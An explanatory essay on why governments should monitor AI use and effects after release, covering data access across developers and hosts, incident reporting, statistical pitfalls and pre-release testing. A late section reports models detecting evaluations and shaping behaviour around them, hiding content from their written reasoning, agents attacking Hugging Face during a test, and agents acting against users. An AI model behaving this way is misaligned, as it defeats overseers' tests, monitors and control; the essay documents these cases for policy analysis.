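# The case for government monitoring of AI use and impacts after release

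## What governments can and cannot see once an AI system is released

Post-deployment monitoring of artificial intelligence means collecting and analysing information about an AI system's use and effects after its release. In October 2024, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should take an active part in this work because very little of the information reached them. That June, Stein and Dunlop (2024) had written in *Safe beyond sale* that in most cases governments do not know whether bodies with a critical role in their country, such as courts and utility companies, are using AI.

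A justice ministry could have asked every court how its staff used AI. It would have learned what court managers knew and chose to report, which might well leave out a clerk who pastes a filing into a chatbot to get a summary. The companies that ran the chatbots received such requests directly, but Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that governments did not yet have the power to obtain figures on who uses which model. Competition authorities were a partial exception, though they mostly used their powers when inspecting particular mergers.

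It is still hard to tell which parts of a state use AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that procurement files, vendor agreements and usage logs would show this, but that outsiders often need an insider, or the government's own account, to get at them. The study instead looks for signs of AI assistance in documents that governments publish. This method can detect AI-assisted drafting, but it would miss a water company that uses a model to schedule repairs.

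### Testing before release, monitoring after it

Governments had better access to models before release than afterwards. By 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to study advanced AI, had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test the abilities and risks of models that the public could not yet use. In these pre-deployment evaluations, testers choose the tasks, run the model on them and grade the output. Rao, Keller and colleagues, in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call such evaluations valuable but observe that testers mostly carry them out in controlled environments, whereas monitoring concerns real-world settings.

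Stein and Dunlop give the example of setting an AI system high-school exam questions. The score measures the system's abilities but is little guide to the harm it might do to a society. A system may also perform differently once someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator, and nobody can list in advance what will happen when two AI systems interact. The question about the courts is even further from what a test could settle, because it is about courts, and examining GPT-4, the OpenAI model that many products used in 2024, would not answer it.

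### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose a court clerk asks an AI legal assistant to summarise a long filing. The assistant is an application, a product that a company has built on top of an AI model. The application developer's software sends the text to a model host, the company whose servers run the model. Those servers produce the summary and send it back through the application. The model developer, the company that trained the model, may also be the host.

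The clerk sees the filing and the summary, and knows whether anyone checked the summary against the filing. The application developer also receives the text, along with the customer's account details, so it can probably tell that the customer is a court, but it does not see what the judge does with the summary.

The host also receives the text, but as traffic from the application developer's account, and it may not know that a court is using the application. Unlike any single application developer, a host can add up requests across every application it serves. Users and application developers often expect privacy from hosts, as Stein and colleagues point out, which can limit how closely a host may look at the text. Hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and for commercial reasons. A model developer that does not host its own model depends on what the host passes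 along. The person whose case the court is deciding sees only the ruling and may not know that AI was involved.

Real products distribute these roles differently. Three of the four arrangements below are named examples from the October 2024 paper, which describes the fourth in general terms.

| Arrangement | Model developer | Model host | Application developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
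| Duolingo Max, a language-learning product | OpenAI (GPT-4) | OpenAI | Duolingo |
| Mistral Large on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Mistral | Microsoft | Any company that builds on it through Azure |
| A downloaded model on private hardware | The company that published the model | Whoever owns the machine | Often the same person or firm |

With ChatGPT, a government would have one company to approach. OpenAI may rent servers from a cloud provider, but it fills all three roles, so it can in principle connect what people ask with who they are and how often they return. With Duolingo Max, that knowledge is split between Duolingo, which knows its learners, and OpenAI, which can compare Duolingo's traffic with that of its other customers. Mistral Large is awkward for a regulator because an official might naturally write to Mistral, which trained the model, when Microsoft's servers handle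 the requests.

Some developers say they lack information about how their models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items about their flagship models. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, stated that they lack information from the firms deploying their models about how intensively those firms use them and for what purposes. On average, the 13 companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, and none published detailed statistics on the amount of use. Anthropic disclosed more than most, with an analysis of one million consumer conversations.

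Even those low averages may overstate how much the companies reveal. Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%, but the index generally gives a point to a developer that says it does not have a figure and names the party that does. A developer can therefore score highly without having the data. That is a reasonable way to grade candour, but a government that wanted the figure would still have to ask someone else for it.

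### Integration, usage, and impact

Stein and colleagues sort post-deployment information into three kinds, and the June essay gives each of them a question.

**Integration information** covers which applications, sectors and regions use a model, and how much. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use is an example. Model hosts could supply much finer figures, such as inference volume (the amount of work a model does in answering requests) for each industry. In 2024 outsiders had to rely on high-level surveys and estimates from online activity. The chain just described would also limit what hosts could report. A host might correctly label the clerk's assistant "legal software" but be unable to separate use by courts from use by law firms.

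**Usage information** describes what people do with a particular AI application. Application developers usually hold it. WildChat, a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, is an example from outside the companies. A log of the clerk's request would also be usage information, since it would show that someone had used the assistant to summarise a filing.

**Impact and incident information** covers harms caused by AI, near-misses, and broad social effects such as changes in employment. An example would be a report that a recruiter's AI tool had rejected applicants because of their names. Companies often struggle to supply this information because the harm happens to people who are not their customers. In 2024, it came mostly from voluntary programmes and from databases that civil society groups compiled from public sources.

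*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the same three categories and finds that disclosure by companies is limited overall.

Stein and Dunlop also distinguish between information that a company already has and need only disclose, and information that does not exist until someone does an assessment. A host can count the requests its servers process, for example, but nobody has a figure for how AI summaries change court rulings, because producing one would take a study of rulings. According to Stein and Dunlop, most companies have the information that needs only disclosing but lack the information that needs an assessment. A law that compelled companies to hand over their records would therefore still leave much of the third category empty.

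### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the model has a host that someone could ask for information. Open-weight models weaken that assumption because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone can then download and run the model.

The use of an AI model can still be visible after its weights are published. Stein and colleagues, who count Mistral Large as open-weight, note that a cloud provider may host such a model, or an application developer may run it on servers rented from Amazon or Google. In both cases the host receives and processes the usage data. But when firms and individuals run the model on their own machines, the hosts are many, small and scattered, and a government has no practical way to collect integration or usage data from them at scale.

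Work from 2024 described private hosting as something application developers and citizens could do "in theory". Later work treats the problem as an ordinary feature of open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, which people generally reach through an interface that the deploying company controls. That company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Open-weight models generally have no such central point. The paper reports more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This number is public, but it is a poor guide to use because one download may end up serving thousands of people or nobody.

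Developers have some indirect ways to learn how a released model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they study abuse of comparable closed systems to infer how people misuse the downloaded ones, and that they monitor modified versions that others post publicly. They can also embed identifying marks in a model or its output, although such marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. The framework acknowledges that these indirect techniques still leave a gap in what developers can see. Inference from closed systems looks especially unreliable for the cases a government would care about most, since a person who runs a model at home to avoid being watched will not appear in the closed system's records.

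This matters more the better downloadable models are, and they have become good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, a narrower gap than in its previous edition. A sharing site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies already made stay in use. The scheme of hosts and application developers therefore covers a large part of AI use but misses a part of unknown size.

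### Where the proposal came from

The idea that governments should monitor AI systematically is older than ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that states build a standing capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. Its suggested pilot projects included tracking AI adoption across sectors and recording cases of harm nationally.

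They asked for much less company information than the 2024 proposal does. In a footnote, they wrote that governments would analyse what is commercially available and would not seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect to get. That is enough for their main examples. A customer can test a face-recognition system for racial bias, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred such systems in 2019. But an OpenAI customer cannot find out how many courts are also customers. That requires data from inside the companies or a survey of the courts.

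In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safe before sale*, a discussion paper by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop on lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration for overseeing foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). *Safe beyond sale* followed on 28 June 2024 as a short essay on the institute's website. It partly summarizes Stein's doctoral work at the University of Oxford, and Jamie Bernardi provided input.

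Bernardi co-wrote the October 2024 monitoring proposal with Stein and Dunlop. The paper lists Stein at the University of Oxford and Dunlop at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but gives only a city, London, for Bernardi. Earlier that year, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) listed Bernardi at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Bernardi worked on that paper during GovAI's 2024 Winter Fellowship, according to the profile *Jamie Bernardi* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Bernardi was also a fellow in 2024. GovAI's website has a page for the adaptation paper, but that does not make the monitoring proposal a GovAI publication.

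A version of the proposal also appeared at SoLaR, a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, as *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). The June essay had asked for more monitoring and better reporting. The workshop paper added a call for governments to join the host's figures, the application developer's logs and the reports of harm, which different parties hold, so that an observed harm could be traced to the use that caused it.

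## The case for linked government monitoring

Stein and colleagues begin by noting that people outside AI companies know little about how AI is used and what effects it has. AI is spreading into courts, health services and large firms, and harms could spread with it before anyone responds. Tests before release miss effects that depend on users, tools and settings. Monitoring after release has worked at least partly in other industries. In AI, civil society groups do most of this monitoring without access to company data, which the companies have little incentive to share. The paper concludes that governments seem best placed to lead.

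The premise that tests cannot *fully* predict later effects is modest, and other researchers support it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that new abilities may emerge unexpectedly after release. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper from Stanford University, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add that firms that adapt a general-purpose model can unintentionally weaken its safety features. A test of the original model would miss that. The limits of testing are a good reason for somebody to keep monitoring models after release, but they don't help decide who should do it.

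Stein and colleagues choose governments by elimination, because civil society lacks access and companies lack incentives. As stated, the argument would also rule out governments, which had hardly more access than anyone else in 2024. But governments, unlike the others, can pass a law to get access. Stein and colleagues make this point only later, when they discuss incident reporting, and add that governments can act as neutral parties and have the resources and authority to follow up.

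The point about authority is sound, but the one about resources is doubtful, at least for the United States. The AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues point out, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Completing the argument would require showing that an actual agency could get the data, employ people able to interpret it and act on their findings, and that the benefits would justify the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. The argument would also be stronger if it allowed the work to be shared. A government could use its powers to obtain data and pay a university to analyse it, which is close to what Stein and colleagues recommend in practice.

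### Linking records to each other and to a remedy

"Interconnected" monitoring requires combining the different kinds of information and tying the result to a specific measure that reduces the risk. Stein and colleagues suggest, for example, using incident reports together with logs of the reasoning that OpenAI's o1 model writes out before it answers to design safeguards against large-scale misinformation.

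A simpler, hypothetical case illustrates the value of the links. Two companies sell AI tools that screen CVs, and over a year an equality regulator receives complaints of discrimination about both.

| Invented example | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 40 | 20 |
| CVs screened | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints per million CVs | 20 | 200 |

Tool A has twice as many complaints as tool B, but tool B has ten times as many per CV screened. A regulator with only the complaints would investigate tool A. It cannot calculate the rates by itself because the companies hold the screening figures.

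So far the regulator has only a better ranking. To get from this to a remedy, it might require tool B's developer to run pairs of CVs through the tool that are identical except for the applicant's name, and to suspend automatic rejections if the scores differ. The next year's complaints and screening figures would give some idea of whether this had helped.

### Why a higher complaint rate does not establish a cause

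People differ in how readily they complain. Suppose tool B's developer puts a complaint link in every rejection email, while applicants rejected by tool A never learn that software was involved. If one in ten victims of discrimination complains about tool B and one in a hundred about tool A, then 20 complaints about tool B represent 200 victims among 100,000 CVs, and 40 complaints about tool A represent 4,000 victims among two million. Both tools harm 2,000 people per million, and the tenfold gap in complaint rates comes entirely from the emails.

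Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, showed what can be concluded when reporting varies like this. They studied groups of people who deal with a single system, such as loan applicants, but their algebra also applies to the two tools. Tool B accounts for 4.8% of the screenings and a third of the complaints, so its share of complaints is 7 times its share of screenings. Call this ratio β. Let *b* be the largest factor by which complaints per case of real harm among Tool B's applicants could exceed the average for all applicants. Tool B's true rate of harm is then at least β/*b* times the average.

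If *b* is 1.25, Dai and colleagues' illustrative value, tool B harms people at at least 5.6 times the average rate. If *b* is 7, as in the story about the emails, this lower bound falls to 1 and the complaints are no evidence against tool B. The bound therefore depends on *b*, which can't be estimated from the complaints. A regulator might estimate it by surveying rejected applicants. The approach can work. On real mortgage decisions and vaccine reports, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed them.

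Even a trustworthy estimate of harm would not show whether tool B caused it. Recruiters at the firms that bought tool B may have discriminated just as much before. The regulator needs a comparison group of similar applicants whom the tool did not screen, or an experiment such as the one with paired CVs. The evidence that Stein and colleagues themselves cite for name discrimination in CV screening comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT, not from monitoring.

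This makes one of their claims too strong. They write that "causal connections can be inferred" between AI use and effects on society once governments combine the listed data points with economic indicators and surveys of affected people. One of their examples is working out AI's environmental impact from inference volumes, which is reasonable because the volume can be multiplied by the energy each unit of inference takes. There is no similar calculation for their other example, inferring economic disparities between men and women from differences in how much they use AI. Men and women work in different occupations, which could affect both their pay and their use of AI, so the two could move together without either causing the other.

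Linked data can support a causal claim if someone designs a comparison around it. Without such a comparison, it is still useful for deciding where to look. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) has roughly this more limited aim. It separates the three quantities that the invented example mixes up: readiness to report, amount of use, and harm per use. It follows one type of harm over time instead of ranking systems, because a constant reporting bias mostly cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. A harm is "escalating" if both use and harm per use are growing, and "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use falls. The framework leaves a harm unclassified when there is too little evidence to tell.

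Mengesha and colleagues' own case study shows how easily reporting can change between years. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases for 2024 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 estimate was based on only 12 database entries. Most of these were about individual people or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase probably comes from a few composite entries, one of which used a number OpenAI had published about its users. Mengesha and colleagues also found that figures on use are missing or private for most types of AI harm. Stein and colleagues want governments to fill that gap.

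### Four recommendations

Stein and colleagues first ask governments to prioritize incident reporting that connects harms to AI use. To start cheaply, a unit such as the UK's Central AI Risk Function, which catalogues risks from AI, could collect evidence of harm from public sources. Later, a government might create an ombudsman for citizens' complaints, gather AI incidents from the regulators of each sector, or make companies report major ones. It should decide early whether the reports are for learning or for holding someone to account.

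They also want governments to set up ways of getting information from companies, starting with a few specific data points while building up the staff to analyse them. Officials should use what they learn from each request to decide what to ask for next. Governments should also support technical methods that make AI use easier to see, such as watermarks in AI output, records of where content came from, and identifiers and activity logs for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks.

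Their list of data points comes with a drawback for each. Five of them are below.

| Data point | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inference volume by sector | Spotting over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Intended use of a request, such as CV screening or therapy | Directing regulators to the most common uses | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
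| Degree of tool use, such as access to a web browser | Judging how far a system could act on its own | The choice of tools may be proprietary |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Research on flattery by chatbots, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample, since users know they are sharing |
| Misuse statistics, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and the figures may help attackers |

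The regulator in the invented example would want data on the intended use of requests, because it could use that to count CV screenings. Inference volume by sector would help much less, because it measures computing work rather than decisions, and every sector hires people. Consented chat logs would miss the problem because rejected applicants have no conversations to donate, even if a recruiter donates some.

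Misuse statistics seem the hardest to use. If a company closes half as many accounts for misuse as it did last year, there may be fewer abusers, they may have got better at hiding, or the company may have cut the team that looks for them. An official who praised the drop could therefore be rewarding the company for better-hidden abuse or weaker enforcement. To interpret the figures, officials also need some measure of how hard the company looked for misuse.

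### Three routes to the data

The least burdensome way for governments to get this information is to ask companies for it. Stein and colleagues use the UK's Office for National Statistics as a model, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. According to Stein and Dunlop, the office receives this data continuously and publishes it for economic research. An AI equivalent might be a monthly feed of inference volumes by industry. Companies would not have to hand over any conversations, and officials could change the request without a new law.

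The analogy somewhat overstates how informative AI usage data would be. A card payment comes with an amount in pounds, and the payment company generally knows the merchant's business. A model host may see only the application developer's account, and two hosts could count "use" quite differently. Someone would have to get agreement on units and categories before the feed was of much use. Companies may also be unwilling to share the data. Stein and Dunlop reported in 2024 that AI companies had declined to commit to voluntary information sharing with public bodies, and the companies that do share are unlikely to be typical.

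A legal duty to provide data avoids relying on companies' goodwill. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the same statistics office require businesses to answer specific surveys, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a framework for AI. The EU's AI Act already contains some reporting duties. However, legislation takes time, and officials must know enough to ask for the right information, because a badly chosen question would produce useless answers even if every company complied.

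The third route is independent research. Researchers have estimated ChatGPT's popularity from web traffic and built datasets such as WildChat, but they mostly work from public sources. A government can fund them, protect them and give them access to data that is not public. This route therefore partly depends on the other two, because a government cannot share records it never obtained. In return, researchers can run studies that establish causes, and they may notice when officials withhold a finding.

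A government could sensibly start by negotiating a voluntary data feed to find out which figures are useful, then require those by law, with researchers involved throughout. Stein and colleagues do not rank the routes. They say only that each route's usefulness depends on the regulatory setting, the industry and the system.

### The record in hospitals, transport and medicines

How much governments should expect from linked monitoring depends on whether monitoring has worked elsewhere. Stein and colleagues cautiously call it "at least partly effective", and more so when it includes follow-up. The studies they cite give more reason for caution than for optimism about its effectiveness.

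For hospitals, they cite two reviews. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, examined 43 studies of systems through which staff report errors and near-misses. Some hospitals had changed their procedures as a result, but there was little evidence that patients did better, and no strong evidence that such systems outperformed other methods of finding errors, such as reviewing medical charts. The systems also take a lot of staff time. The review quotes an estimate that the British system uses the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees filling in forms full time.

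Stavropoulou and colleagues concluded that reporting could work better if clinical teams ran it instead of central hospital departments. This is awkward for the proposal, because a national AI regulator would be much further from the events being reported than a hospital's central departments are.

The other review, *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals*, by Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, covered 41 studies and 479,483 reports. Only 15 of the studies described any action a hospital took to prevent a repeat. Stein and colleagues cite the two reviews for the claim that reporting works best when hospitals connect it to standard corrective actions. Goekcimen and colleagues do recommend this, but their finding was that studies seldom mention any action. In the studies that gave the reporter's profession, nurses had filed 83.7% of the reports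 and physicians 4.8%. Goekcimen and colleagues also warn that a high reporting rate may reflect a good reporting culture rather than greater danger, so hospitals have the same problem as the regulator with tools A and B.

Transport provides a more encouraging example. Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, describe an American agency with about 400 full-time staff that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but has no power to regulate. They judge its recommendations to have been remarkably effective at reducing deaths when regulators and industry adopted them. However, the board's method is quite unlike linked statistics, because its investigators establish the cause of a particular crash by examining it in detail, with help from all the interested parties.

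Those parties include manufacturers and operators, and *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) warned that their conflicts of interest could compromise an investigation. It also found that the board was short of training, equipment and facilities. Still, the transport record supports adding to the AI proposal a team that can get the logs from a single serious incident and find out what happened. The team would be better suited to investigating a chatbot that gave lethal advice than to investigating discrimination, which often shows up only across thousands of decisions.

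Regulators can add a warning to a drug's label or take the drug off the market when reports reveal a danger, but company studies in Germany appear to have contributed little to such monitoring. Spelsberg, Prugger and colleagues (2017), in *Contribution of industry funded post-marketing studies to drug safety*, examined 558 studies that companies registered there from 2008 to 2010, supposedly to watch for rare side effects in drugs already on sale. The companies planned to enrol more than a million patients and pay doctors over €217 million. The researchers could not link a single side-effect report in the drug regulator's public database to any of the studies, and they found published papers for only five. Contracts required many of the doctors to keep the results confidential.

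Stein and colleagues cite this as a warning about monitoring that industry pays for, but it is just as much a warning about governments. German law required companies to send identical notifications to three authorities, yet the authorities reported 499, 558 and 598 studies for the same period. A third of the notifications that Spelsberg and colleagues analysed lacked the required number of patients or doctors. Two of the authorities at first refused to release the information, and Transparency International's German branch had to sue both. Companies filed thousands of pages under this law, but there is little sign that anyone was reading them with drug safety in mind. An AI reporting law could easily end up the same way.

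### Stanford's proposal for adverse event reporting

*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), made a narrower proposal. It recommended a government-supported system for reporting AI failures and harms, and argued that this need not require a new agency or large new spending. Gailmard and colleagues worked out the design in their longer paper after surveying 11 existing reporting systems, most of them run by or with American public bodies.

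They would make reporting compulsory only for a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, and place the duty mainly on the core developers. Everyone else, including users, could report lesser harms voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent. This follows aviation, where people who report a safety problem to a confidential system can avoid having their flying certificates suspended. Existing channels would handle AI incidents where possible, so a failure in a medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration.

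This has practical advantages over asking for a broad range of usage data. A company has fewer secrets to protect, and an agency with a small staff can read a small number of serious reports. But many ordinary harms fall outside the compulsory part. Discrimination complaints like those in the invented example would probably reach the system only if somebody chose to send them, and a rejected applicant who did not know about the software would not know to send one.

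Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reports alone cannot show how large a risk is. They say policymakers need usage statistics to judge a risk's size and causes, including how widely a model is deployed or how often people make a certain type of request. Even if a regulator with the Stanford system received all 60 complaints about tools A and B, it would still have to ask the two companies how many CVs they had screened.

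## Three other views of how AI should be overseen

A regulator that asks two companies how many CVs their tools screened assumes that checking a product after release is worth the effort, that the companies would not have published the number anyway, and that a government ought to have it. There are serious objections to all three assumptions.

### Checks before release

Discrimination in CV screening suits the case for monitoring because a regulator that finds it this year can reduce it next year. Some harms have to be prevented the first time. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first incident report may come after an outbreak has begun. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A test before release can reveal the danger while only the developer has the model. Holding the model back then keeps it from every possible user, including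 people who would have run it at home, where no government could have monitored them.

Shevlane and colleagues' *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) is an early statement of this approach. Bernardi and colleagues cite it as an example of managing risk by identifying harmful capabilities and then changing how companies develop them and make them available.

Anthropic now works roughly this way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests of a single model released in two forms. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The version for general use has additional safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the more permissive one. Monitoring could not have replaced that decision, because Anthropic had to make it before there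 were any users.

Stein and colleagues don't dispute this. They want monitoring in addition to such tests, and suggest that the British and American institutes extend their voluntary testing agreements to cover data from after release. They also argue that records of real use and harm help researchers decide which risks to tackle first. For example, a tester with time to examine only ten kinds of abuse could use these records to choose ones that people attempt.

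The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted a larger change. In *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California*, written for the center in October 2024, Omaar argued that American policy should shift towards safety after release. California's governor had just vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Omaar faulted for trying to identify risky models solely from assessments before release. Omaar wanted the safety institutes to test products already on the market, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did with face-recognition systems when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. Some commercial systems that were good at identifying bare faces did not adapt well to masked ones.

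The example of the masks supports testing again when circumstances change, but not testing less beforehand. Omaar also thought tracking every use of a general-purpose model was impractical and would have started from incidents instead. Starting from incidents would be too late in the case of the weapon, and the equality regulator would still lack its screening figures.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests leading systems both before and after release, according to a UK government factsheet.

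Tests before release also depend on companies' cooperation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay, with model access and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A government that distrusts companies' usage figures has some reason to worry about such arrangements too.

### Adapting to AI that is already in use

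Restricting models becomes harder as more organisations learn to build them. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore propose that governments also work on "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent.

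Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its documents. The model's developer could train it to refuse, or close the criminal's account. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures capability-modifying, because they change what AI can do or who can use it. The targeted company can also adapt, by making its employees' contact details harder to find, training them to recognise the emails, and keeping some false documents among the real ones in case the theft succeeds. These adaptations work just as well if the criminal has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

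Adaptation needs monitoring because of how it is defined. The definition holds fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they are available, so a fall in successful thefts counts as adaptation only if criminals could still get the same AI. Thefts might fall because fewer criminals tried, or because just as many tried and the staff stopped falling for the emails. Both would be adaptation, but officials would need to know which had happened to decide which measures to keep, so someone has to measure use as well as harm. Monitoring can also help officials decide at the start whether to spend money on fraud training or on something else. Stein and colleagues cite the adaptation paper for this purpose, urging governments to study AI agents early so that companies and individuals can learn how to adjust.

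### A model that suspects a test, and a test that did harm

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents as parts of the same job. It uses "monitoring" to mean watching what a model does, which is narrower than tracking AI's effects on society. Two events in 2026 showed why a single check is not enough.

AISI examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the finding, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives the figure. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in use, and a model that suspects it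 is being tested might behave better than usual.

The model could suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of transcripts had a score indicating that the model's awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

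The 96% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real use. If the model considered whether it was being tested just as often while summarising filings for the court clerk, its behaviour in tests might be representative after all. That comparison requires data from real use, so the people who rely most on tests have their own reason to want monitoring.

Some monitoring has become harder too. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Stein and colleagues proposed combining incident reports with logs of such reasoning, which now look less dependable than they did in 2024. Counts of requests by industry are unaffected.

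The other event was a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, estimated that about 700 agents took part. The agents were not serving customers, so data on customer use would not have revealed the attack. Similar problems have occurred inside other companies. The Decoder reports that a METR study of agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

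The break-in is a problem for both sides, because monitoring that begins at release would have started too late, and the attack happened during the kind of test that others regard as the main protection. The obvious remedy is to make incident reporting cover development as well as products. Such incidents can already affect judgements about release. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations.

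### Companies and researchers as the monitors

Even if monitoring is necessary, companies could do it instead of governments. They already have the logs, and they can analyse them at a scale few agencies could match, without sending conversations to a ministry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real outside systems during evaluations. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, which suggests that a company searches its records more carefully when an outsider will see them.

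Anthropic and OpenAI have also published studies of how people use their chatbots. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of the software tools available to agents, compares the results of those studies with results for other services. The table shows some of these results as percentages.

| Service and period | What the percentages measure | Computing and mathematics | Education | Office work | Use in the US |
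|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, Jan–Sept 2024 | Conversations | 6.5 | 5.6 | 13.1 | No figure |
| ChatGPT, May 2024–June 2025 | Usage, approximated from a chart | 36.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 | No figure |
| Claude.ai, Nov 2025 | Conversations | 36.0 | 16.2 | 8.3 | 26.0 |
| Claude through its developer interface, Nov 2025 | Usage | 51.7 | 4.1 | 15.1 | No figure |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, May–Nov 2025 | Tokens (small pieces of text) | 58.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 47.2 |

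An official looking for the share of AI use that is for computing would find estimates ranging from 6.5% to 58%. Some of the difference is probably real, since developers use OpenRouter and all sorts of people use Bing. But Microsoft's method assigns a general activity to several occupations, which makes use look more evenly spread. OpenRouter's figures are shares of text, so one long programming session can outweigh many short questions. Role-play makes up 17% of its tokens, and Stein had to classify it under arts, design and entertainment because the scheme sorts everything by occupation. The location figures also measure different things, because OpenRouter's come from customers' billing regions.

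The court clerk's use does not appear separately in these figures because legal work falls under "other", which ranges from 9.5% to 59.6% across the services. The studies agree on some broad patterns. For example, the studies of Claude.ai, ChatGPT and the search company Perplexity all found that people in richer countries use AI more. Company research can evidently detect a pattern that strong, but a regulator could not add the services' figures together.

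An industry body could agree on common definitions without a law. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has started this work. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that companies share usage figures, support research into effects on work and the environment, report incidents and breaches of their policies, and publish summaries of user feedback. They found that model providers collected some of this information but generally did not share it. Companies feared exposing trade secrets and expected legal or market scrutiny, and without agreed responsibilities they could easily say that reporting was someone else's job. The plan is largely voluntary, but Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that policymakers should consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests.

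Researchers would be less inclined to protect a company's reputation. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) proposes several ways to get them information. Users could donate their chat histories through a company tool or a browser extension. Companies could publish statistics on sensitive uses, such as medical questions, after asking experts what they need to know. Companies could also try letting researchers analyse logs in a secure environment without taking the data away, though Nicholas is unsure whether existing techniques protect privacy well enough for this last option.

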